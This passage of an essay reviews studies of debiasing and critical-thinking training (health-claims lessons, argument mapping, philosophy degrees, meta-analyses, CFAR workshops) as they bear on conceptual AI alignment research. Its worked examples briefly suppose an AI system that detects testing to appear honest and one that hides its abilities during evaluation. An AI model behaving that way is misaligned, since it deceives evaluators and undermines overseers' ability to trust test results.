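In Uganda, children who had the lessons did better a year later, but children without the lessons improved more, perhaps because they were a year older and had seen the test before. The gap in pass rates between the groups shrank from 42 percentage points to 29. In Kenya it shrank from 28 points to 21, so by this measure the lessons had lost about a quarter of their effect. Chesire and colleagues put retention of the pass rate at 88%, although their formula gives 83%, and neither figure accounts for the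 control group.

The loss of participants in Uganda is a more serious problem, because children in the control schools were much less likely to take the second test. Nsangi and colleagues calculated a worst case by leaving out enough top scorers from the taught schools that both groups were missing the same share of children. This reduced the taught schools' lead from 17 points to 6, so missing children can't explain the whole effect.

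The Ugandan test also covered an idea that the lessons had left out, which is that a person may get better after a treatment but not because of it. A year later, 36% of the taught children answered both questions on this idea correctly, compared with 27% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points. The differences for the 12 taught ideas ranged from 11 to 30 points, so the gain on the untaught idea was about the same as the smallest gain on a taught one.

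The randomised trial found transfer after a year, but it was near transfer. The lessons had covered the weakness of personal stories and the need for fair comparisons, and a child who understands both has little left to work out to reach the untaught idea. The questions were also in the same format and about the same subject.

There is less evidence that the lessons changed what children do. After a year, taught children in Uganda were 8 points more likely to say they would find out what a treatment claim was based on. At the end of term they had been more likely to say they would check whether it was based on research, but after a year that difference was no longer clear. In Kenya, similar differences lasted. But these are children's predictions about their own behaviour, made just after lessons or tests that made the desirable answer clear. Chesire and colleagues mention interviews and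 observations suggesting that at least some Kenyan students use the skills in daily life, but they don't expect a single round of lessons to have large long-term effects on decisions or health.

They also report that some students were sceptical of ideas that challenged their existing beliefs about treatments. This is confirmation bias applied to the lesson itself, and it would be a problem in any course, because people can accept a rule about evidence until it counts against their own beliefs.

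### Drawing an argument

An undergraduate seminar at Princeton trained students on philosophical arguments, which, unlike health claims, usually can't be tested by experiment.

The students learned argument mapping, which *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills* (2015) defines as showing the structure of reasoning visually. An argument map is usually a diagram of boxes and arrows, in which each box contains one claim and the links show which claims support which. The argument about 500 honest tests has three claims:

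- The AI system will behave honestly when people rely on it.
  - *because* it behaved honestly in 500 tests
  - *and* the tests were like the situations in which people will rely on it (unstated)

The two lower claims belong together under one "because", since neither supports the conclusion without the other. If the researcher had also examined the system's inner workings and found no sign of deception, that would be a separate reason with its own "because", and it could support the conclusion even if the tests were worthless.

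Each objection goes under the claim it attacks. "However, the system can tell when someone is testing it" goes under the unstated assumption, because it doesn't dispute what happened in the tests. Drawing the map requires writing that assumption down, whereas someone reading the argument as prose could easily be impressed by 500 tests and miss it.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied 105 first-year students who took the seminar between 2013 and 2017, in classes of fifteen. For 12 weeks, the students mapped arguments from real philosophical texts, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. The teachers rarely explained the readings. Students worked out the structure of the arguments in groups of two or three, drew more maps at home, revised them after comments and then got detailed written feedback. The course was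 designed to give them at least ten hours of practice a week.

The 56 control students were also first-years at Princeton. The researchers could not assign places at random, so they mainly recruited students who had wanted to take the seminar but found it full. This is a good substitute for random assignment because both groups were interested in the subject. Everyone took a set of logical-reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) at the start of the semester and a different, equally hard set 85 days later. The questions use short passages on other topics and look very different from the class exercises.

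Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and control students got 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues report this difference as d = 0.71, dividing by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores themselves gives about 0.5. The seminar students had started 1.5 questions behind the control students, which may have given them more room to improve. Adjusting for starting scores reduces their advantage to 1.5 questions, or a d of slightly under 0.4. That is still a worthwhile gain on a test that wasn't written for the course, but ten hours a week is a lot of time to spend for it.

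Other recent studies of argument mapping give some reason for caution. Cullen and colleagues report that these studies found only slight gains on LSAT questions, and effects three times as large on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. They suggest that the California test is a poor instrument, and they think their own students gained more because the students worked on real texts and got better feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but as far as their article shows, nobody has yet replicated the Princeton result with other students.

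The essays are more relevant to conceptual research. For one unit in one semester, the 15 seminar students had the same readings and essay topics as a large introductory philosophy course. A grader who didn't know who had written which essay, or what the study was about, marked all 15 seminar essays and 44 from the other course. The seminar students structured their essays better, presented the arguments more accurately and understood them better, with an overall d of 0.87.

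Of the results in this literature, this one comes closest to measuring what matters for conceptual research, which is the quality of written argument on a question without an answer key. But it comes from a single class of 15, and the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.48. The seminar students had also gone through an application process, while the lecture students in this comparison had not applied to the seminar, so some of the lecture students might have written worse essays from the start.

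The essays measured how well students understood other people's arguments. A conceptual researcher also has to come up with new ones, and Cullen and colleagues leave to future studies how students move from mapping arguments to writing their own. The study also doesn't show that the maps caused the improvement. Control students didn't get ten hours a week of argument analysis without diagrams, so practice and feedback might explain most of it. The researchers didn't test anyone after the semester ended.

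### What a philosophy degree adds

A philosophy degree gives students years of practice at analysing arguments. Philosophy students have done well on standardised tests for decades, but this might be because good reasoners are more likely to choose philosophy. In earlier work, the philosophers Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already did far better than the general population on puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

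Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, tried to separate the two explanations using survey records from 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students reported their scores on the SAT, a college admission test, when they started, and some cohorts reported scores on the LSAT or the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for graduate school, when they finished. Prinzing and Vazquez estimated how philosophy majors would compare with other students at the end if both groups had entered with the same SAT scores.

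Later cohorts instead filled in two questionnaires at the start and end, one about their intellectual habits and one that mainly measured open-mindedness. The adjustment for these cohorts used students' own first-year answers.

| Outcome at the end of college | Philosophy students' advantage after adjustment (d) | Rank among subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
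| GRE Quantitative | no significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of mind (questionnaire) | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Open-mindedness (questionnaire) | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The adjustment was necessary because students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT had 57% higher odds of majoring in philosophy. Without it, the estimated effect of the degree would have included skills that students already had when they started.

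But adjusting for SAT scores removes only the differences that the SAT measures. The scores contain some noise, so part of the philosophy students' initial advantage will remain, though probably a small part. If their true verbal ability were 0.6 standard deviations higher at entry (an invented figure) and a tenth of the variation in SAT scores were noise, the adjustment would miss about 0.06 standard deviations, which is far less than 0.48.

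The larger problem is that students may differ in skills the SAT doesn't measure. Prinzing and Vazquez point out that it has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy may have attracted students who were already better at logic than their SAT scores suggested. Selection also continues in college. Students who discover in their first philosophy courses that they are good at arguments are likely to stay, while those who struggle often change subject. SAT scores from before college can't fully account for this sorting.

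Preparation may explain some of the LSAT result too. Philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as other students to take the LSAT, and students who have long planned to go to law school may practise more for it. Prinzing and Vazquez found some evidence against another explanation, that only the best philosophy students took the tests. High SAT scores predicted taking the GRE or LSAT about equally well among philosophy students and others.

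Philosophy students had no advantage on the quantitative test, which makes it less likely that they were just more ambitious or better at taking tests. This also fits the results for graduate students, who improved most at the kinds of reasoning their subject made them practise. Bishop and colleagues cite a controlled study in which a philosophy course made students more reflective than a course in another subject did. So studying philosophy probably improves verbal and logical reasoning somewhat, though the true effect may be much smaller than the differences in the table.

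The questionnaires deserve less weight, since a philosophy degree could also teach students which answers look good. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that people can flatter themselves in self-reports, and that high test scores show only that people reason well when someone prompts them and gives them a reason to try. In a shorter article, also called *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, Vazquez and Prinzing disclose that the American Philosophical Association, which would benefit from a favourable result, helped to fund the research.

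### Professional philosophers and the order of the cases

Bishop and colleagues mention two studies suggesting that professional philosophers are not much less prone to bias than other people, even if a degree in philosophy makes people somewhat better at reasoning. One of them, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman's *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), found order effects in philosophers' moral judgments, meaning that their verdict on a case depended on which other case they had considered first.

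In one moral dilemma, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by throwing a switch that sends it towards one person. In another, you can save them only by pushing someone in front of it. A person who considers the push first may be horrified by it and then condemn throwing the switch as well, to be consistent. If they had considered the switch first, they might have approved of throwing it. The order shouldn't change the verdict, because the facts of the switch case are the same either way.

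In the finding on moral dilemmas that Morewedge and colleagues cite, philosophers did no better than other academics. Self-selection makes this more striking, because people who go into philosophy tend to be unusually reflective before they start, which should make philosophical training look more effective than it is. The training may still protect them against other errors, since moral dilemmas are only one kind of problem, and one where people have strong feelings.

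The result doesn't contradict the gains on the LSAT. An LSAT question gives you the premises and tests whether you can see what follows from them, whereas an order effect changes which premises you find plausible. Someone could correctly map an argument that begins with "it is permissible to throw the switch", and the map wouldn't show that they would have rejected that premise if they had read the cases in a different order.

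Conceptual research depends heavily on premises of this kind. A researcher might imagine an AI system that hides its abilities during a test, decide whether this counts as deception, and build a definition on the answer. They might have answered differently if they had first thought about an employee who keeps quiet about a skill to avoid extra work. Better logic wouldn't reveal this order effect, but it might show up if several colleagues judged the same cases in different orders before hearing the definition.

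## What the meta-analyses show

The Princeton essays came from one class of 15 students, and a single teacher taught both of the classes that learned the five rules. Results like these don't tell us how well reasoning lessons usually work. A meta-analysis tries to answer that question by averaging many studies, with more weight on those that have less random error. In the simplest version, a study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so a trial with 200 people in each group counts about ten times as much as one with 20. If some lessons probably work better than others, analysts add a second term:

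weight = 1 / (standard error² + variance of the true effects)

This makes the weights more equal, because even a huge trial measures only one kind of lesson.

The average can still be misleading. If half of all lessons have an effect of 0.6 and the other half do nothing, the average is 0.3, which is wrong for every lesson. Missing studies can also distort the average. With 20 people in each group, a result is statistically significant only if the observed d is at least about 0.64. If journals printed only significant results, a lesson with a true effect of 0.1 would seem to have an effect above 0.6, and adding more such studies would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

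### Fifty-four trials with students

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, collected 54 randomised trials of debiasing lessons with 10,941 participants. The team screened 19,636 abstracts to find these trials, according to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post by two of its members. The team also asked for trials on LessWrong, in *Know of any randomised trials teaching debiasing in schools*. Such requests can turn up unpublished null results.

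The main estimate comes from 41 of the studies. Trained students were less likely than control groups to commit the biases, with g = 0.26 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39. An effect of that size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, and the ends of the interval correspond to the 56th and 65th percentiles. A randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time.

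The interval describes uncertainty about the average, but its width also allows a rough estimate of how much the studies' results varied. It implies a standard error of about 0.064. If the 41 studies were weighted equally, the standard deviation of their results would be 0.064 × √41, or about 0.4. If the results also followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the studies would have found no benefit or a harmful effect, and one or two would have found an effect above 1.

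Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias. Bias here means problems in the research, such as flawed randomisation or selective reporting, and an "unclear" rating can mean only that a paper left out the details. They also found some risk of publication bias. If these problems distorted the average, they probably made it too high.

According to the post, games worked better than lectures, and training on several biases together worked better than training on one. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, while confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge". In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, says hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what bias is.

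It is hard to know which of these features matters. The Sirius games each combined lessons on several biases with practice and feedback, so trials like these could make all three features look helpful even if only one was. The result for overconfidence also calls for caution. Feedback is easy to give when people state their confidence as a number, but in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments the skill people gained this way carried over poorly to other tasks.

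We can infer little about far transfer from the average. Swaryandini and colleagues conclude that lessons can reduce bias on the tasks they target, but leave open whether students learn anything deeply enough to use it outside the classroom.

### The search for retention and transfer

Korteling and colleagues looked specifically for evidence that debiasing lasts and transfers. Of the 52 articles they screened, 29 did not properly investigate whether an intervention reduced a cognitive bias. Another six tested only near transfer, and five tested neither transfer nor retention. The remaining 12 tested retention, and only one of them, the racing experiment, also tested transfer.

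That count reflects a strict definition of transfer, under which a study had to measure realistic behaviour outside the training without telling participants it was doing so. The reviewers also left out broader research on reasoning, including Fong and Nisbett's study, which tested people two weeks after training them in the law of large numbers. They acknowledge that their search terms may have missed studies that described debiasing in other words. So the review found one good field test of debiasing training, but there was more evidence on whether reasoning transfers.

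The 12 articles are also not fully independent evidence. Eleven tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases that mattered to intelligence agencies. None followed people for more than 12 weeks, and Korteling and colleagues think studies should run for at least a year.

In one of the articles, Rhodes and colleagues compared five debiasing games with a video about the same biases and with an unrelated video, a comparison the Pittsburgh experiments lacked. All five games and the related video reduced bias, and after eight weeks four of the games had reduced it more than the related video. In a second experiment with three of the games, two beat the related video on the day of training, but none did 12 weeks later. People who saw the unrelated video also improved, apparently from practice on the tests, but less than people who played the games. This suggests that the games taught people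 something, but that pre-post gains overstate how much.

The reviewers are harsher about anchoring. They call the second Pittsburgh experiment's results for this bias meaningless because people's answers to different anchoring questions were so weakly related. This is slightly too strong, since people did improve on those questions, but the improvement may not reflect any general resistance to anchoring.

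Korteling and colleagues suspect that training rarely changes the underlying causes of bias, which they think lie in how the brain works and how it evolved. If it did, they argue, there should be much more evidence of transfer. But only one of the studies they reviewed looked for transfer in the field, and it found some. With so few tests, it's uncertain whether training transfers, and the shortage of evidence is a poor reason to think that it doesn't.

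The evidence on retention has improved since their review. The philosophy students who learned five rules were still ahead after 16 months, and the Kenyan students who learned to judge health claims were still ahead after a year. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* tested high school students' tendency to see causes where there are none. In a typical task, 75% of patients recover whether or not they take a medicine, yet people tend to conclude that the medicine works. The training reduced this error six months later, on a task with a different set-up and content. This is better evidence of transfer than a repeat of the original task would be, but the new task had the same underlying structure, so it wouldn't meet Korteling and colleagues' standard.

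### Critical thinking in general and in a subject

Philip Abrami and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis on critical thinking in 2015. They found 867 relevant studies from 1930 to 2009 and based their main results on the better ones, according to *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a review by Clearing House Unterricht, a German service that summarises education research for teachers. The table uses figures from the service's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023).

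| | Effect size (g) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| **What the test measured** | | |
| General critical-thinking skills | 0.30 | 341 |
| Critical thinking in a particular subject | 0.57 | 97 |
| Willingness to think critically | 0.23 | 25 |
| Knowledge of the subject | 0.33 | 140 |
| **How long the teaching lasted** | | |
| One hour to two days | 0.66 | 13 |
| Two days to a semester | 0.33 | 99 |
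| One semester | 0.27 | 130 |
| More than a semester | 0.23 | 96 |

An effect of 0.57 takes an average student to the 72nd percentile. We would expect the larger gain on subject-specific tests if near transfer is easier than far transfer. In one of the studies, twelfth-grade chemistry students learned to sort questions by type and to ask more complex ones. They then had to examine claims about a chocolate diet and a toxin in apple juice, and did much better than untrained students. Those topics were new, but students could use both the questioning method and their knowledge of chemistry, which they have less chance to do on a general test.

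The researchers did not test whether the difference between 0.57 and 0.30 was statistically significant, though. The two averages also come partly from different studies, so some of the gap may be due to differences in teachers and students rather than to one kind of test being further from the lesson.

The duration figures are not good evidence that two days of teaching achieve more than a year. The differences were not significant, and only 13 results came from the shortest courses. Short courses may do well because researchers test people soon afterwards, on questions close to the lesson. Small studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished.

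Teaching that combined realistic problems, discussion and mentoring had an effect size of 0.57, though this came from only 19 results. Teaching general principles and then applying them to a subject had an effect size of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for teaching the principles alone, but the differences between these types of instruction were not significant.

Effects vary widely around the average of about 0.3. *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions*, an earlier meta-analysis, reports an average of 0.341 from 161 effects, with a standard deviation of 0.610. It also reports a Q statistic of 1,768. Q would be about 160 if every lesson had the same true effect and the results differed only by chance. So differences in the lessons, students or tests mattered a great deal, and a new course could easily do much better or worse than average.

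These averages also leave out recent work. Schoute and Alexander (2023) reviewed 45 studies of critical-thinking interventions in higher education published in 2010 or later, after Abrami and colleagues' search ended.

### What extra teaching adds to a degree

Students also learn to think critically without a special course. Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel combined 71 research reports in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016). According to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015), they estimated a gain over four years equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 72nd percentile, which corresponds to a d of about 0.58. Because this is a change over time, some of it may come from growing older rather than from going to college.

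Huber and Kuncel found that teaching aimed at general critical thinking did not add to this gain in the long run. Nursing programmes, for example, require students to develop critical thinking, but nursing students improved no more than other students. Huber argues that extra lessons take time students could spend on reading, writing, mathematics or technical skills.

This may be consistent with Abrami and colleagues' finding that critical-thinking lessons work, because a lesson can put students ahead at the end of a course without leaving them ahead at the end of a degree. Suppose a first-year course raises students' scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and ordinary coursework raises scores by 0.58 over four years. If the course teaches the same skills that other students pick up later, both groups may finish 0.58 above where they started, and those who took the course will just have learned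 the skills sooner.

This argument has limits. A nursing programme can list critical thinking as a goal without teaching it well, so its failure to add anything doesn't show that good teaching would fail. According to the published article's abstract, which is more cautious than the press summary, programmes across a whole curriculum "do not necessarily" produce extra long-term gains. Still, anyone selling a general reasoning course to graduates should have to show that it teaches something a degree doesn't.

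College may now improve critical thinking less than the estimate suggests. Huber and Kuncel found that gains had shrunk over the 48 years covered by the studies they reviewed, perhaps because students now arrive with better skills or because more of them arrive unprepared. A later study by Liu, Roohr and colleagues (2021), *Are Fourth-Year College Students Better Critical Thinkers than Their First-Year Peers?*, appears to have found little difference, judging by its subtitle, which begins "Not So Much".

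### Why the detective game seems so much better than average

Morewedge and colleagues reported effects above d = 1 for games, even two or three months later, whereas the average effect Swaryandini and colleagues found was 0.26. Much of the gap arises because the game figures measure how much players changed, while the 0.26 compares trained students with control groups. The nearest equivalent in the Pittsburgh experiments is the game's advantage over the video at follow-up, about 0.3 to 0.5. If the video had an average effect of 0.26 compared with no training, the game's full effect would be roughly 0.6 to 0.8. That is well above average but not extraordinary, especially for an expensive game with repeated practice and personal feedback.

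The missing control group probably isn't the whole explanation. In Abrami and colleagues' collection, studies that only compared students before and after a course averaged an effect of 0.39, versus 0.30 for randomised experiments. Some controlled studies also found very large effects, including the study of the philosophy class that taught five rules and the French experiment with the fruit puzzle.

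Both of those studies tested exactly the rule that people had just learned, as did many questions in the Pittsburgh experiments. Swaryandini and colleagues' average also comes from tests of the biases that students had studied, but a test can target a bias without repeating the format in which students practised avoiding it. Their trials also included lectures, which did worse than games.

For a typical debiasing course, an effect of 0.26 is therefore a better first guess than 1. A course with good practice and feedback might do considerably better on questions like the ones it used, but not necessarily elsewhere. The racing experiment used the same detective game and found an effect of about 0.33 on a decision that nobody had linked to the training.

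### Can training reduce confirmation bias?

The detective game also reduced confirmation bias, which Swaryandini's team found almost impossible to reduce. One possible reason for the difference is the teaching method. Korteling and colleagues' summaries show that training videos often failed to reduce this bias even when games did. Videos had no effect in one experiment with CYCLES and one with MACBETH, and in another experiment confirmation bias rose slightly, though not significantly, among people who watched a video. If most lessons in schools and universities resemble the videos more than the games, their average effect on confirmation bias could be close to zero even though some games reduce it.

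Confirmation bias was harder to reduce even with the games. In the first experiment with CYCLES, playing twice improved retention for confirmation bias but not for the other two biases. With MACBETH, repeated play likewise helped against confirmation bias but not against the attribution error. This suggests that people need more practice to overcome confirmation bias than some other errors.

The difference in samples probably matters less. Swaryandini and colleagues studied students, while Morewedge and colleagues recruited people in Pittsburgh, but confirmation bias also fell among the players of CYCLES, who were students.

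What researchers measure is probably more important. Players of the detective game have no reason to want their guess about a stranger or a hidden rule to be true, so nothing discourages them from using the trick once they know it. By contrast, the post about Swaryandini and colleagues' review describes people who understand confirmation bias but still look for information that supports what they already believe. The weak results in the registered report on ideological conflict, where the evidence concerned people's own views, fit this pattern.

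The abstract of the 2025 review complicates this explanation because it singles out representativeness as hard to overcome, and the Pittsburgh training reduced that bias more than any other. But representativeness covers several errors too. In an experiment with another game and a slideshow, training reduced three kinds of representativeness bias but not the gambler's fallacy. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a bias is trainable because the bias's name refers to different mistakes in each.

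The harder kind of confirmation bias is the relevant one for conceptual research, because researchers mostly have to judge arguments about ideas they already hold, sometimes ones they have built a career on. A trial could test both kinds in the same people. After the training, everyone would solve a new hidden-rule puzzle. Some weeks later, without a reminder, they would judge mixed evidence about a policy they support. If they improved only on the puzzle, they would have learned a useful way to test guesses, but not how to be fair to evidence against their own beliefs.

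## Applied-rationality workshops and what participants report

These meta-analyses mostly covered lessons for school and university students. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches adults, some of whom have gone on to do conceptual alignment research, so its workshops are a closer match for would-be alignment researchers than school lessons are.

According to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2012. A typical workshop lasts four days or slightly longer. About 25 participants stay in a large house with the instructors, take classes, practise techniques in pairs on problems from their own lives, and talk into the evenings. The standard price was $3,900 from 2012 to 2020.

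### Two of the techniques

*Comment reply* (Salamon, 2022), posted below Salamon's retrospective on CFAR, lists several techniques that she thinks help people think. One is goal factoring, where you write down the goals an action serves and look for a better way to reach each one. For example, a researcher who reads every new paper in her field may do it partly to find ideas and partly to put off writing. A monthly conversation with a well-read colleague might give her most of the ideas in a tenth of the time. Once she has written down that she is also putting off writing, she may decide that this goal isn't worth serving.

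Another is double crux, a way for two people to handle a disagreement. Each looks for claims that would change their mind about the main question, and they try to find one they share. Suppose Maya thinks an AI system that behaved honestly in 500 tests is safe to release, and Tom disagrees. Maya would change her mind if the system could tell a test from ordinary use, and Tom would change his if it couldn't. They can now investigate together whether it can, instead of repeating their conclusions.

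Double crux is the more relevant of the two for conceptual research. It applies the lesson of the hidden-rule puzzle to beliefs people actually hold, by making them say what would prove those beliefs wrong. If it worked, it could reduce the kind of confirmation bias that most debiasing lessons seem unable to reduce. But CFAR's main outcome study measured very little that would show whether it reduces that bias.

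### A survey before the workshop and a year later

Keys reports on people who attended CFAR workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. About a week before their workshop, 196 people filled in a survey, and 135 of them (69%) filled in another an average of 361 days later, with gaps ranging from about six months to a year and a half. Participants were 27 years old on average. The study had no control group.

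The table lists all 24 outcomes. The figures are pre-post effect sizes that use the ordinary spread of scores, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Area | Significant improvement (d) | No significant change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; satisfaction with life 0.17; satisfaction with love life 0.15 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
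| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; belief in own ability to solve problems 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; belief that people can change 0.07; openness to experience 0.01; perfectionism −0.07 |
| Behaviour | Emotions help more than hinder 0.41; finding useful techniques 0.34 | A logic puzzle 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
| Productivity | Good habits on projects 0.45; motivation at work 0.24 | Efficiency at work 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

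With 24 outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one false positive if nothing had changed. Thirteen improved, so participants really did answer differently a year later.

Most of the gains came on questions where people rated a general tendency and could easily see which answer was better. The largest gain was on a four-part scale of project habits, where people rated how regularly they plan specific tasks, think about obstacles in advance, find out what others did in similar projects, and finish what they start. Ratings improved significantly for every habit except finding out what others did, which is the closest of the four to looking for evidence. That habit resembles the Good Judgment Project's advice to its forecasters to begin with a comparison class.

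Participants' answers to questions about countable facts mostly didn't change. They didn't work longer hours, and their incomes rose little, if at all. The income data rule out an improvement much above 0.15 standard deviations, though a year is a short time for better habits to affect pay. Scores on a scale of useful conversations also stayed about the same. The scale combined whether participants had talked in the past week about their own biases, whether a friend had suggested an improvement, and how often they had discussed ways to be more effective. The share who had recently discussed their own biases rose from 56% to 64%, but that could easily be chance.

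One countable outcome did change, as the share of participants in a romantic relationship rose from 58% to 67%. Keys thinks this explains most of the rise in participants' satisfaction with their love lives. The workshop may have helped, but some single people in their twenties find a partner in any year, so without a control group we can't tell whether it did.

The most important limitation for conceptual research, which Keys himself states, is that the study did not focus on participants' epistemics, meaning how well they form beliefs. The personality questions included openness to ideas, which didn't change (d = 0.06), but openness doesn't measure how well someone judges ideas. A participant could have become happier, better organised and more motivated while holding mistaken theories as firmly as before. The only direct tests of reasoning were four short items on biases and reasoning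 errors.

### Four questions about reasoning

Those four items tested calibration, anchoring, framing (whether people's preferences depend on how a question is worded) and a logic puzzle. To prevent practice effects, CFAR gave each item to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half a year later.

This meant Keys had to compare about 60 people with about 60 others, instead of comparing all 120 or so with their earlier selves, so differences between individuals added a lot of noise. The Pittsburgh experiments avoided the problem by using new questions each time.

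Keys found no statistically significant bias in calibration, anchoring or framing even before the workshop, so these three results can't show whether the workshop works. Participants may have been unusually unbiased, or the samples may have been too small to detect a bias that was there. Keys favours the second explanation.

In the puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

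The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. If she is, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her. It is tempting to answer that you can't tell, because you don't know which is the case.

This kind of reasoning is useful in conceptual research, where people often stop when they don't know a crucial fact, even though the conclusion would be the same either way. Half the participants tried the puzzle before the workshop, and 34% of them got it right. Of the other half, who tried it a year later, 43% did. In the psychology study that Keys took the puzzle from, only 14% got it right.

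The difference of 9 percentage points was not significant. The puzzle was a poor test, though, because a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 26 points. The standard error shows how little chance the study had of finding a real improvement. With about 61 people in each group, it is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 61 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 61) ≈ 0.088

or nearly 9 percentage points. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, so here it would have to be at least 17 points. If the workshop truly raised the success rate from 34% to 43%, a study of this size would detect the improvement only about 18% of the time. It would take about 450 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

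Neither CFAR's critics nor its supporters can therefore cite the study as evidence about whether the workshops improve reasoning. Even a significant result would have been weak evidence about reasoning in general, because it would have come from a single puzzle.

### Could something else explain the gains?

Keys discusses four reasons the improvements might not be real effects of the workshop, and is unusually open about them for someone evaluating his own employer. Some of his replies are stronger than others.

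The first worry is that participants gave answers that made them look good. Keys replies that researchers have validated many of the scales. For example, people who score high on the happiness scale also seem happy to their friends. He adds that any such bias should be about the same in both surveys, and might be stronger in the first, when participants were about to meet the organisers.

Validating the scales doesn't help much, because a scale can rank people correctly by happiness and still shift upwards for all of them if a workshop teaches them to describe their lives more positively. Keys puts less weight on two measures where this kind of shift is likely, planning for obstacles and the helpfulness of emotions. These account for much of what looks impressive in the table. Planning for obstacles had the largest gain of the project habits (0.48), and the helpfulness of emotions had the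 second-largest gain of all 24 outcomes. The increase in satisfaction with work is easier to believe, since people already know before a workshop that being satisfied with their work is good.

The second worry is attrition, since 61 people didn't answer the later survey. Keys makes a good case that this had little effect on the average. He combined the measures that had improved into one score, on which the average gain was 0.54 standard deviations of the individual changes. The quickest tenth of respondents had gained far more than the rest, but among the others, people who answered late had improved almost as much as those who answered early. If those who never answered followed the same trend, the average gain for everyone would be 0.51.

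He also followed up with nonrespondents from two workshops, which raised the response rate there from 77% to 88%, and the average gain at those workshops was again 0.54. This check is limited because the follow-up added only about five people. But attrition can't plausibly explain the whole result. To cancel the average gain, the 61 missing people would have had to get worse by an average of about 1.2 standard deviations. Even if they hadn't changed at all, the true effects would be 69% as large as the published ones.

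A third possibility is that participants would have improved anyway as they got older. Keys points out that happiness, emotional stability and extraversion don't normally rise during people's twenties. Conscientiousness does, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, compared with 0.24 among participants.

Keys also used the variation in when people answered. If people were steadily improving, those who answered after 15 months should have gained more than those who answered after six. If steady improvement explained the entire gain of 0.54, the correlation between time elapsed and gain would be about 0.16. Keys found −0.05, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.12. So steady improvement probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but it could still explain half of it.

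This check would also miss a sudden change. Someone who decides to improve their life might sign up for a workshop, leave a job they hate and start exercising, all within a few months. They would be better off after six months, and no better off after 15 months than they were at six, just as if the workshop had helped them.

The last worry is regression to the mean, and Keys answers it least convincingly. If people sign up when they feel stuck, they will probably feel less stuck a year later whether or not they attend. Keys notes that many participants sign up months in advance, which gives them time to return to normal before the first survey. He also asked CFAR's staff whether participants tend to arrive at a low or a high point in their lives, on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high). Five replied, with +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2. The average is close to zero, but the staff disagreed on the direction,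 and all five stressed that they were guessing.

CFAR could have tested this easily by giving people the same survey when they applied. If their scores had already risen by the week before the workshop, regression to the mean would have been a likely reason. CFAR could also have used people waiting for a later workshop as a control group for a few months, without keeping anyone away for a year.

Keys deliberately counts every way a workshop might change someone, including new friends and a new self-image. So even if the workshops caused all the improvements, the study wouldn't show that the techniques caused them.

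### The 2012 trial and the friends' ratings

CFAR ran a small randomised trial with its first workshops, in the summer of 2012. It admitted 15 applicants at random and used 17 others as controls. The only published results seem to be a few remarks. According to Keys, the trial found significant increases in emotional stability and in people's belief that they can solve problems (both p < 0.01). Income, happiness and exercise did not visibly rise.

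The trial was too small for any of these results to be strong evidence. With 15 people in one group and 17 in the other, a difference must be about one standard deviation to reach p = 0.01. In the larger survey, the gains in the same two traits were 0.13 and 0.16. If those later figures are right, the trial must have greatly overestimated the effects, even allowing for different ways of calculating d. Keys himself warns that small studies with many outcomes tend to overestimate effects. The absence of a rise in happiness is also weak evidence, because if the workshops raised happiness by 0.19, the gain in the later survey, a trial this small would have had less than a one in ten chance of detecting it.

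In 2012 CFAR also tried to measure how well people reasoned, which is closer to what matters for conceptual research. Before the workshop, it interviewed people about intellectual topics and had raters score their reasoning. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR didn't repeat the interviews afterwards and dropped them from later surveys. As a result, those surveys mostly covered things that were easy to measure.

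A member of the control group later complained that CFAR had never reported the trial's results. CFAR agreed that this was a mistake and promised to post the results, but no full report seems to have appeared.

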